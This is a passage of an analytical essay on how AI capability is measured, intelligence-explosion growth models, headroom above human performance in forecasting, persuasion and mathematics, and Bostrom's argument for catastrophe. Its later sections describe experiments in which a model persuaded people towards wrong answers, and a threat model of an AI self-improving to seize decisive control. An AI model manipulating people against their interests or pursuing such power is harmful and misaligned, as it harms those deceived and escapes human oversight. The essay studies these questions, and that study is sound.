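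Both scores have risen very quickly since the tests were introduced. Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8 per cent on the full exam in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), and Mazeika and colleagues reported in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025) that the best agent completed only 2.5 per cent of the freelance projects. Academic questions and paid projects are very different tasks, so this is evidence that abilities rise together over time. The two scores rose at different rates, however, and models can rank differently on different tests. Anthropic's announcement gives Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra about the same score on the Remote Labor Index, 21 per cent, but GPT-6 Astra might still be much better at some of the projects and worse at others.

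### Where one number misleads

A single index is most reliable for comparing models released years apart. An AI system with an ECI of 150 is very likely to beat one with an ECI of 120 on most of the benchmarks in the index, however those benchmarks are weighted. The index is much less reliable for choosing between two recent systems with similar scores, because the differences that matter between them are mostly ones the index leaves out.

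The ECI is even less suited to showing when AI has passed people. It gives each benchmark one level of difficulty, which works reasonably well for models because they mostly find the same benchmarks hard. People often find different ones hard. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and difficult for AI, while the reverse is true of Humanity's Last Exam. If we put a person on the same scale, the benchmarks that people find trivial would suggest a very high score and the exam a very low one. Bostrom pictures AI climbing past a human baseline, but although the line for AI may summarize the models fairly, there is no single height at which to draw the baseline. Testing whether a system meets Bostrom's own definition of superintelligence requires comparing it with people one domain at a time.

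An index also measures only the abilities its tests cover. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* sorts the tests in another well-known index under knowledge work, coding, science and general, with no heading for persuasion or for strategy against an opponent. The general factor gives some reason to expect that a model with a high score would be good at these too, since benchmarks from different categories agree almost as well as those from the same one. But all of those categories contain tasks that developers can readily score and train for, unlike long-term strategy. Researchers could add a persuasion test to the table, run it on models released at about the same time, and measure its loading on the general factor.

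## Whether a measure of intelligence can grow without limit

Good's intelligence explosion is a claim about how fast intelligence grows, but the same progress can look explosive on one scale and steady on another. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord works out which claims about explosive growth depend on the choice of scale.

### One chess program, three curves

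Suppose a chess program gains 400 points a year on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for chess. Each year it plays the same opponent, which never improves and which was its equal at the start. Ignoring draws, the results look like this:

| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Expected share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 2 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
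| 3 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same program, but its lead in Elo points grows linearly, its odds of winning grow exponentially, and its share of games won levels off below 100 per cent. Ord calls this problem measure-dependence. He points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, in which the ratio between two players' strengths gives the odds. Papers that contrast "linear" progress in chess with exponential progress elsewhere could equally well have called the chess progress exponential.

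The odds have a true zero, so one player's odds can be ten times another's. But Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the odds measure winning, which is not quite the same as ability. The best chess engines never lose to people, yet we might hesitate to call them infinitely better at chess. The difference between winning and ability is greater outside games. If one model beats another on a coding test 99.9 per cent of the time, its odds are about 1,000 to 1, but it doesn't follow that it is 1,000 times better at writing software.

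### The standard growth equation

Many models of an intelligence explosion use a single equation:

rate of change of A = k × A^r

A is some measure of an AI system's ability, k is a constant, and r determines how strongly present ability speeds up further improvement.

- If r is below 0, A keeps growing but ever more slowly.
- If r is 0, A grows in a straight line.
- If r is between 0 and 1, growth is faster than a straight line but slower than exponential.
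- If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential.
- If r is above 1, A reaches infinity on a definite date. Its graph has a vertical asymptote, which mathematicians call a singularity.

For example, suppose r is 2 and A starts at 1, with an initial growth rate of 1 per year. A reaches 2 after six months, 4 after another three months, and 8 after another six weeks or so. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into one year.

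Economists who apply the equation to AI research often let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, so doubling A lets the same computers do twice as much research. Researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts, and good ideas get harder to find, both of which hold research back. If λ measures how much extra researchers help and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, then r = 1 + λ − β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, r is 1.2 and A reaches infinity in a finite time. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.8 and A grows more slowly than exponentially.

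Ord notes that such a model describes an explosion of labor, not of intelligence, since the AI does more and more research without getting any cleverer. He thinks the model may still be a useful lower bound, because AI could also do research on making itself more intelligent.

In this equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord shows that this is a quirk of using powers of A. Suppose instead that A grows at a rate proportional to A × log A. With a suitable constant, a system that starts at 10 reaches 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three, because each year's value is the square of the last. After ten years A has 1,025 digits, but it is still finite. It stays finite on every later date because, although each doubling takes less time than the last, the times shrink roughly like the series 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, whose sum has no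 upper limit.

This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each became more productive as the logarithm of their number rose, perhaps by learning from the others. Ord admits that this requires a rather exact balance, which duplicated effort or scarcer ideas could easily upset.

### Rounds of improvement take time

The equation also treats improvement as continuous, whereas AI developers build one system and then use it to help build the next. Ord compares this with the howl that builds when a microphone picks up its own sound from a speaker. If the two are 30 meters apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. A continuous equation is accurate enough for steps that short, but a round of AI development can take months or years.

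Suppose each round takes six months and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over five rounds. The continuous version of the same rule would reach infinity by the end of the first round. With separate rounds, A is finite at any given date, because only finitely many rounds can finish by then and each adds a finite amount. A steeper rule would produce larger numbers, but they would still be finite.

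So A can reach infinity only if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. Ord discusses an example that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, published in 1985. In it, AI takes over the work of doubling computer speeds, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would be complete within four years.

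Ord proves that A reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time and the gains add up to infinity. The size of each gain hardly matters. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A, A grows extremely fast but never reaches infinity. With slightly shorter rounds, of 1/n^1.01 of a year, A reaches infinity even if the nth round adds only 1/n.

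Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and thinks it is very unlikely to approach zero. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds but affects only a small part of the system. Better pretraining takes months, and a new way of manufacturing chips can take decades. He finds it plausible that growth would be faster than exponential while the rounds were getting shorter, become exponential at machine speed once they could get no shorter, and eventually level off.

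Self-improving AI could still advance quickly without this kind of unlimited growth. Suppose some measure of AI grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the next, and so on. It would never reach infinity, but after a year it would be about 310 times its starting level. Ord adds that even if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, society would have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

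### Infinity at 100 per cent

Some measures can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. One example is the mean time between failures, which engineers often use. An AI agent that does hour-long jobs and gets 90 per cent of them right fails about once every 10 hours of work. At 95 per cent it fails once every 20 hours, and at 99 per cent once every 100. If its reliability rises from 90 per cent by one percentage point a year, the mean time between failures grows faster each year and becomes infinite in the tenth, but this means only that the agent has stopped making mistakes at this kind of job.

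Ord compares this with a puzzle about black holes. The first mathematical description of a black hole had a singularity at its edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it was only an artifact of the coordinates. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, made a similar point about chess. If a program's intelligence, I, rises steadily to 1, which represents perfect play, then 1/(1 − I) goes to infinity, although the program has only finished learning chess. The same formula converts reliability into time between failures. Hutter thought the original scale, I, was more plausible.

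METR's time horizon, one of the best-known measures of AI progress, has a similar weakness. METR times people on various tasks, mostly involving software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In Ord's view, an infinite time horizon would mean only that a model could do such tasks of any length without failing. The model might still be bad at learning from experience or producing original ideas, and another model might solve much harder problems with less computing power.

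Horizons also produce odd results if we treat minutes as units of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. Lewis points out that this upgrade added more minutes than all earlier progress combined, though it was only about 1.3 doublings. Lewis suspects that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. If so, a steady gain in a model's ability would produce an exponential gain in its horizon, and the curve would reflect how human task times grow as much as how AI improves.

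### What survives a change of measure

Two changes of measure matter most here. One replaces a score with its logarithm, as in converting odds to Elo ratings. The other replaces an unlimited score with one that has a maximum, as in converting odds to the share of games won.

| Claim | Using the logarithm | Using a measure with a maximum |
|---|---|---|
| One system is better than another | Survives | Survives |
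| A system overtook the best person on a certain date | Survives | Survives |
| Progress is exponential | Fails | Fails |
| Progress is faster than exponential | May fail | Fails |
| Progress reaches infinity on a certain date | Survives | Fails |

Ord calls two measures "similar" if one grows without limit whenever the other does. Elo and odds are similar, so anyone looking for a vertical asymptote could use either. A vertical asymptote would stay at the same point under the logarithmic measure that worried Chalmers.

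One measure of intelligence could grow without limit while a very different one levels off. Suppose self-improvement gave an AI system unlimited effective compute. Many problems would become easy, but Ord doubts that the system would necessarily be good at every kind of intellectual work. Much recent progress comes from training models on tasks with checkable answers, and performance might level off on tasks whose answers can't be checked. A measure of efficiency could therefore go to infinity while the system was still worse than people at some things.

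The claims in the top two rows are the ones that a definition of superintelligence by tasks relies on.

### Speed and intelligence

Hutter also asked what exactly would explode. He imagined a society of simulated people running on computers that keep getting faster. If the computers speed up the people and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants will notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. Outsiders will see a society that moves too fast to follow and may make enormous progress each year, even though nobody in it has become more intelligent.

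If the computers speed up only the people, the people will have more time to think about each thing they observe. Hutter expected this to improve their decisions, though perhaps only up to a point, since there may be a limit to what anyone can work out from limited information. He therefore didn't think speed and intelligence were entirely separate, but he argued that speed alone doesn't explain why people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms.

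The distinction between doing more work and solving harder problems affects what the economists' models can show. If AI becomes a thousand times more efficient, a company can get a thousand times as much work out of it and may well outperform its rivals at any job with a deadline. But if a problem needs an idea the AI would never have, the extra efficiency might not help. Bostrom's definition is somewhat ambiguous here, because "cognitive performance" could mean how much a system gets done in a day or how hard a problem it can solve.

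Whether intelligence has an upper limit depends partly on the world a mind acts in. In a world that contained only tic-tac-toe, no amount of computing power could improve on a perfect strategy. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but calculating it is far beyond any existing computer, so programs can keep getting closer to it. The real world is far more complex than chess, and Hutter thought the scale of intelligence there might have no limit.

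Hutter's own measure, universal intelligence, has a maximum, but he resisted the conclusion that this makes an intelligence explosion impossible. Among agents near the top of the scale, a tiny lead might decide which of them survived, much as a fraction of a second can decide a race. He also distinguished two ideas that people often confuse. An "intelligence explosion" is a rapid rise far beyond the human level, while an "intelligence singularity" is infinite intelligence in finite time. A maximum rules out the singularity, but it rules out the explosion only if human intelligence is already close to the maximum.

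### Where an explosion might stop

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling:

- Intelligence itself may have limits. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn some facts, would lose some games that began unevenly, and could not predict chaotic systems very far ahead.
- Resources may run out. A system that had perfect hardware and software but only one star to power it might be less intelligent than one that could use a whole galaxy, and spreading through the galaxy would take a very long time.
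- The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer.
- The best possible neural network may make far worse use of computing power than some other kind of program.
- Training data may leave out a lot, especially knowledge that people have trouble putting into words.
- The AI that starts the process may have flaws that stop it well before any of these limits.

People sometimes assume that self-improving AI would stop only at the first of these ceilings, and then predict its behavior as if it were perfectly rational or knew everything. Ord warns against this, because an intelligence explosion might end much lower, and explosions that began with different systems might end at different levels. The warning applies to arguments that assume a superintelligence would find a way around every obstacle, since AI could improve itself very quickly without becoming as intelligent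 as anything could be.

A natural limit on intelligence would be weaker evidence against superintelligence. Ceglowski may be right that there is one, but a machine can be far more intelligent than people without reaching it. Chess programs are superhuman even though none can win more than 100 per cent of its games. Few believers in superintelligence claim that intelligence will become infinite. Ord isn't sure that anyone working on these models thinks so, and he quotes Ray Kurzweil, a leading popularizer of the technological singularity, as finding it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

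The skeptics have a better case against the claim that intelligence is growing exponentially, because the claim cannot be true or false until someone names a measure of intelligence.

### "Twice as fast"

A good test of this is the November report by AP (2026) that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year before. A reader might take this to mean that the company was releasing twice as many models, or that its engineers were getting twice as much done.

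In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Its staff had spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that the published estimate relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

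Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR had further evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how far it supports the estimate.

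The multiplier would also differ for other quantities, which Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, discusses in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capability depends on better software and more computing power. If each had supplied half of the earlier growth, and computing power kept growing at the same rate, software would have to improve three times as fast for capability to grow twice as fast. She puts the likely range at two to three times.

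Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If computing power matters as much as their labor, labor has to speed up by roughly the square of the speed-up in software, or about four to nine times. Cotra thinks the figure by now may be about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, though she calls it very uncertain. So on her account, it could be true to say that the same company in the same year is working two, three or ten times as fast.

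Even on a named index, whether progress accelerates depends on how the index spaces its scores. Lewis points out that Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve as its capability rises, and that a simpler assumption fits the data about equally well. He suggests that an earlier acceleration, in 2024, might be partly an artifact of the many new reasoning benchmarks introduced around that time. The newest models were especially good at reasoning, and these benchmarks separated models more sharply than older ones did. He regards this explanation as far from proved. Epoch AI estimates that progress in 2024 sped up by 90 per cent on its own index but by only 40 per cent on METR's time horizon, and warns that progress may have sped up less on work whose correctness is hard to check.

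Money has a true zero and agreed units, and Lewis thinks economic indicators may be the least bad summary of AI progress, but they can also mislead. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total would have grown faster as Anthropic's share of it rose, even if neither company had sped up.

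The choice of measure has practical consequences for Anthropic, whose safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra summarizes it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. She thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed it. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026), METR attributes most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, to AI. But the same assessment produced both an estimate of 1.9, which is close enough to 2 for the policy to apply, and one of 1.4, which is not.

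## How much room there is above human performance

AI can surpass people at a task only if the task has headroom, which is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Tic-tac-toe has none, and chess turned out to have a lot. Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is unusual and that there are "relatively few real-world cognitive tasks" on which AI could "blow past human performance". This claim can be tested, unlike their claim that superintelligence is incoherent, and they named two tasks to test it on.

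### The two predictions

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and especially when those teams have "simple automated tools". They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

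The word "simple" matters because a team that could consult the rival AI could always match it. A simple tool is presumably something like a program that averages the team's estimates, so the prediction could turn out to be false. "Meaningfully" is harder to pin down. Narayanan and Kapoor admit they don't know how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting (giving probabilities that don't match how often things happen) or limited patience in persuasion.

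They expect little headroom because they think both tasks have a high irreducible error, meaning error that nobody can avoid because the outcome depends partly on chance. Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If p is the true chance of an event, given everything anyone could know today, and f is the forecast, the expected score is:

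p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Suppose a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning. A forecast of exactly 70 per cent has an expected score of 0.21, which is the best possible, and a forecast of 80 per cent has an expected score of 0.22. A better forecaster could remove only the extra 0.01. So if the best human teams usually came within ten points of the true chance on questions like this, even a perfect machine would improve on their scores by less than 5 per cent.

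Chess has no such floor, because everything relevant is on the board and a player who calculates further finds better moves. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that forecasting has a fairly simple computational structure, so trained teams with basic tools can get close to the best possible accuracy. A team forecasting an election can average the polls and check how far similar polls have missed in the past, and a computer that did the same sums a million times faster would reach the same answer.

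### Alexander's objection

Scott Alexander accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to think people are already close to the limit. Apart from his point about evolution on the savanna, he argues mostly from recent history in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying forecasting systematically in the 1980s and later identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did much better than the previous best. Around 2015 Metaculus developed better ways of combining many people's estimates. Alexander suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor, writing in 1980, would have put the limit at the level of professional pundits, and in 2010 at the level of individual superforecasters. He compares this to seeing that the fastest runner reaches 25 miles per hour and concluding that nothing can go faster.

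Narayanan and Kapoor denied that biology fixes human ability, and they replied that irreducible error isn't fixed either, because better data lowers it. For example, a new kind of poll might divide candidates with a 70 per cent chance of winning into a stronger group with a 90 per cent chance and a weaker group with a 40 per cent chance. If 60 per cent of the candidates fell into the stronger group, the lowest possible Brier score would drop from 0.21 to 0.15, and people could use the new polls just as well as AI could.

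The two sides partly talk past each other, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they can't tell exactly where they disagree with Alexander. Both sides accept that forecasting has improved and will improve further. Alexander's history helps Narayanan and Kapoor's case, since the improvements he lists came from training and tools, which they say make up human ability.

But even if the limit does move as data improves, Narayanan and Kapoor still need to show that trained teams stay close to it, and the simple structure of the calculations is only weak evidence of that. Much of forecasting is deciding which facts matter and how similar a past case is, and people might do that badly without anyone noticing. Neither side has measured how much avoidable error the best human teams still make. Alexander concedes that forecasting may have less room for improvement than most tasks and that his opponents "have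 chosen their example well".

### Tournaments against professional forecasters

When Narayanan and Kapoor published their predictions in April 2025, AI was clearly worse than the best human forecasters. Several papers had claimed otherwise, mostly after testing models on events that had already happened. Metaculus's review *AI Forecasting in 2026* explains that such tests are unreliable because a model may have seen the outcome in its training data, or may find it in a web page that a search engine has misdated. Live tournaments avoid this problem because nobody knows the answers yet.

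Metaculus runs one in which a team of its ten best-performing bots (automated AI forecasters) competes with ten professional forecasters on the same questions. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. A score of −20 means that where the professionals gave the outcome 70 per cent, the bots gave it about 57. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bot team's average scores:

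| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant lead for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals were still ahead in the latest season, but chance could easily explain the gap. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the teams were equally good, was 0.935. The implied margin of error is about 6 points either way, so either team could have been slightly better. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a somewhat more precise result for the spring, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37.

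Individually, the professionals did better than this suggests. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer. But professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Most bots did much worse than the best ones, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

Bots did better still in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the seasonal cup for the first time. A month earlier, AI agents had held five of the top ten places. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close, though he also works with a company that makes AI forecasters. But the cup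 winner beat individuals, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mostly about teams.

These tournaments also aren't an exact test of the prediction because many of the questions aren't geopolitical. One in the spring asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver. The professionals may also use more than simple tools, since human forecasters now use language models. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on an old model, GPT-4 Turbo, made their forecasts 24 to 28 per cent more accurate. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that AI improves the human side of the comparison. But if professionals with AI can only tie with bots, they add little to what the bots can do alone.

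### Parity with a baseline from 2024

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters. About half of its questions come from data series, such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that the best language models trailed superforecasters by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress, and that the trend suggested they would catch up in November 2026.

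AI systems probably reached parity with superforecasters early. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent news, divides each question into smaller ones and combines forecasts from several models. It ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. Seventeen entries ranked above superforecasters on a preliminary table for the data questions, where being able to look up many numbers helps.

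The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions. It warns that this estimate gets less reliable over time and that the results fit parity better than AI superiority. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects more bluntly that the superforecasters stopped competing two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the complaint is fair. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for the fall of 2026. The Metaculus results also point to parity, and they are better evidence for now because both teams answered the same questions at the same time.

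Comparing forecasters with market prices bears more directly on irreducible error. On ForecastBench's market questions, entrants see the current market price, which combines the judgments of everyone who has bet, and they could simply copy it. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) checked whether anyone did better than that. Of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark in August, 442 scored worse than the price they had seen. None clearly beat it, after a correction for how likely it is that at least one of so many would seem to beat it by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

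We would expect this result if market prices were already near the limit. We would also expect it if AI had an advantage too small for the test to detect, because a correction for 527 comparisons hides all but large effects. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in July, Alexander expected the real proof to come from AI making a great deal of money on prediction markets and in the stock market, and he believed start-up founders who told him that their AIs already did. Steady profits over thousands of bets would be good but not conclusive evidence of headroom, since a trader can also make money just by reading the news a minute before everyone else.

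The forecasting prediction still holds, since AI has caught up with the best human forecasters but hasn't meaningfully outperformed them. The evidence for it is weaker than it was in 2025, though. Alexander would also expect AI to match the best forecasters before surpassing them, so parity alone doesn't favor either side.

### Persuading people to pay a price

Narayanan and Kapoor's other prediction is only about persuading people to do things that leave them worse off. They complain that researchers often test persuasion without any such loss. In one study of dangerous capabilities, some tests merely asked people whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI. Others asked for a small sacrifice, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity anyway. Neither kind of test is much help in predicting whether an AI could talk an employee into handing over the company's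 passwords.

The same limitation applies to one of the most widely cited recent experiments, reported in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025). In it, 900 people held short online debates with either another person or GPT-4. In some debates the opponent received basic personal details about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, it was more persuasive than the human opponent in 64.4 per cent of the comparisons that weren't ties. Without them it had no clear advantage. The participants only reported how far they agreed with a proposition before and after the debate, and they had nothing to lose by changing their minds.

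*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) comes closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. Participants took a quiz and could earn money for correct answers, while a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them towards the right answer or a wrong one. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. When trying to steer participants towards a wrong answer, Claude succeeded about 46 per cent of the time and the human persuaders about 35 per cent. Participants misled by Claude earned less as a result.

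These participants did act against their own interests, but only because they believed something false. Getting someone to choose the wrong capital city on a quiz is easier than getting them to do something they know will hurt them, and a few wrong answers did them little harm. The human persuaders were also ordinary participants, whereas the prediction is about trained people. A fair test would compare AI with experienced salespeople or fundraisers and ask listeners to give up something they would miss, such as a day's pay, which is about as far as researchers can ethically go.

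Relatives of several people who killed themselves have blamed conversations with chatbots. These cases may show that a chatbot can contribute to terrible harm, but we can't tell from them whether it is more persuasive than a human manipulator, because there is no human to compare it with. The evidence that AI can out-argue ordinary people is fairly good, but the prediction about trained people and real sacrifices is mostly untested.

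An AI also doesn't need superhuman skill to have a large effect. If it persuaded only one person in 1,000 to send money to a stranger, ten million conversations would produce 10,000 victims. Banks could therefore face a serious fraud problem even if Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about skill is right.

### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics has almost none of the irreducible error that limits forecasting. Whether a theorem is true doesn't depend on luck or future events, so humans fall short only by failing to find proofs. In 2026 this shortfall turned out to be large.

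In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that, for points on a flat surface, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows barely faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, computers can't efficiently do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods, unless P = NP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's post *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859.

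One result that autumn showed how far the best human method was from the limit. The fast Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies, takes about n log n steps for n measurements, and people had found no method whose step count grew more slowly. Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal* (2026) describes OpenAI's proof that, in the standard model of such calculations, about n√(log n) steps are enough and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. For a million measurements, log n is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the best human method used about 4.5 times as many steps as necessary, leaving aside constant factors.

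Narayanan and Kapoor could say that mathematics is one of their "relatively few" exceptions, since it has fixed rules and clear outcomes, as chess does. But they attributed computers' advantage at chess to speed of calculation, and that explanation fits these results less well. In 2026, AI also found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, which the mathematician Terence Tao thought brute force would have been highly unlikely to find. Moshkovitz's remark also suggests that the Unique Games proof needed a new idea as well as fast computation.

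They could also point out that people chose the problems and that an open problem is one people haven't solved yet. Mathematicians might have proved the Riemann hypothesis in another century, so a system proving it first wouldn't show that people could never have done it. But this is a weak reason to deny that there is room above human performance, because a system that does in 2026 what the best people would have done in 2126 is far ahead of them.

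Mathematics can count as one exception or many, depending on how someone divides up tasks. Rankings of AI systems depend on the same choice. Cryptography, physics and algorithm design all rely on mathematics, so an advantage in it could help in many fields that a list of tasks would count separately.

### Headroom and checking

The ability to check results, as a computer can check a formal proof, doesn't fully explain where AI can surpass people. Every well-written forecasting question eventually gets a definite answer, yet AI has only matched people at forecasting.

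Checkability mostly affects how quickly AI can learn a task, while irreducible error limits how well anyone can do it. Models can practice on proofs much as they do on programs. An election forecast may take months to resolve, and even then a candidate with a 30 per cent chance sometimes wins, so one result is weak evidence of whether the forecast was good. A model therefore learns much less from each forecast than from each proof. AI's failure to outperform humans at forecasting so far could mean that there is no room for improvement, or just that AI needs longer to learn.

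Some forecasts are hard to check. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions, and names conditional forecasts as a remaining challenge. One example is a forecast of how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Only one party wins, so nobody sees what would have happened if the other had won. Governments need conditional forecasts whenever they choose between policies, and matching top humans on traditional questions doesn't guarantee that AI can match them on these.

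For tasks that only people can judge, we may not be able to see room above human performance even if it exists. If readers score essays, an essay that is better in ways they can't appreciate won't score any higher. The same problem arises in mathematics. In September, Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners declared that solving famous problems is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. No computer can check whether a proof has helped people understand something, or whether a new question was worth asking. So the lack of superhuman results in such areas is poor evidence that people are near the limit.

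### What would refute each side

The Metaculus tournament could refute the forecasting prediction fairly soon. A 10-point lead means giving 77 per cent to outcomes that the professionals gave 70. If the bots kept that lead for several seasons, on geopolitical questions and against a team with simple tools, it would be hard to deny that they had meaningfully outperformed people. ForecastBench offers a similar test. Language models had been improving by about 0.016 Brier points a year, and superforecasters scored 0.081 in late 2025. If the models matched the superforecasters and then improved at that rate for two more years, their error would be about 40 per cent below the human level.

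If the bots instead stayed level with professionals for several years while the underlying models kept getting better at mathematics and other work, that would be strong evidence that forecasting has little room above human performance. For persuasion, the deciding evidence would be either an experiment in which AI got people to make real sacrifices much more often than trained persuaders did, or repeated failures to get that result.

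The forecasting test matters less to Alexander's argument than to Narayanan and Kapoor's. He already grants that there may be little room above human performance in forecasting, so a plateau would only remove one of his examples. Narayanan and Kapoor chose forecasting because they thought people were already near the limit, so their general claim would be hard to defend if AI easily passed people even there. A plateau would support that claim less than it seems to, because two hand-picked tasks can't establish that few tasks have large headroom. Testing that would require drawing up a long list of real cognitive tasks without knowing how AI performs on them, picking some at random, and measuring how far the best people fall short of the limit on each.

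## Whether arguments for catastrophe need superintelligence

Some arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe depend on superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. They fail if people are already close to the best possible performance at most cognitive tasks, because no machine could then meet his definition. Other arguments are unaffected, because they require only that AI becomes very good at a few dangerous tasks, or that people use it badly or depend on it too much.

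### One system far ahead of the rest

Bostrom's argument in his 2014 book uses the concept most directly. Benthall restates it as a series of propositions, which run roughly like this:

1. A system that is intelligent enough compared with all others will have a "decisive strategic advantage", a technological lead big enough for complete world domination.
2. A system is likely to gain this advantage if its intelligence grows explosively.
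3. Any intelligent system will try to increase its own intelligence, because this helps with almost any goal.
4. Machines are probably easier to improve than brains, so a machine that tries is likely to succeed.
5. A machine's goals are unlikely to match human values.

The conclusion is that a machine could end up deciding humanity's fate in pursuit of goals that people don't share.

If intelligence has no single scale, the first proposition is hard to defend, because it may be impossible to rank two systems with different strengths. A defender can repair it by replacing "intelligent" with "good at strategy, hacking, persuasion and technological research", which are among Bostrom's cognitive superpowers. The charge of incoherence therefore weakens the argument only to a limited extent.

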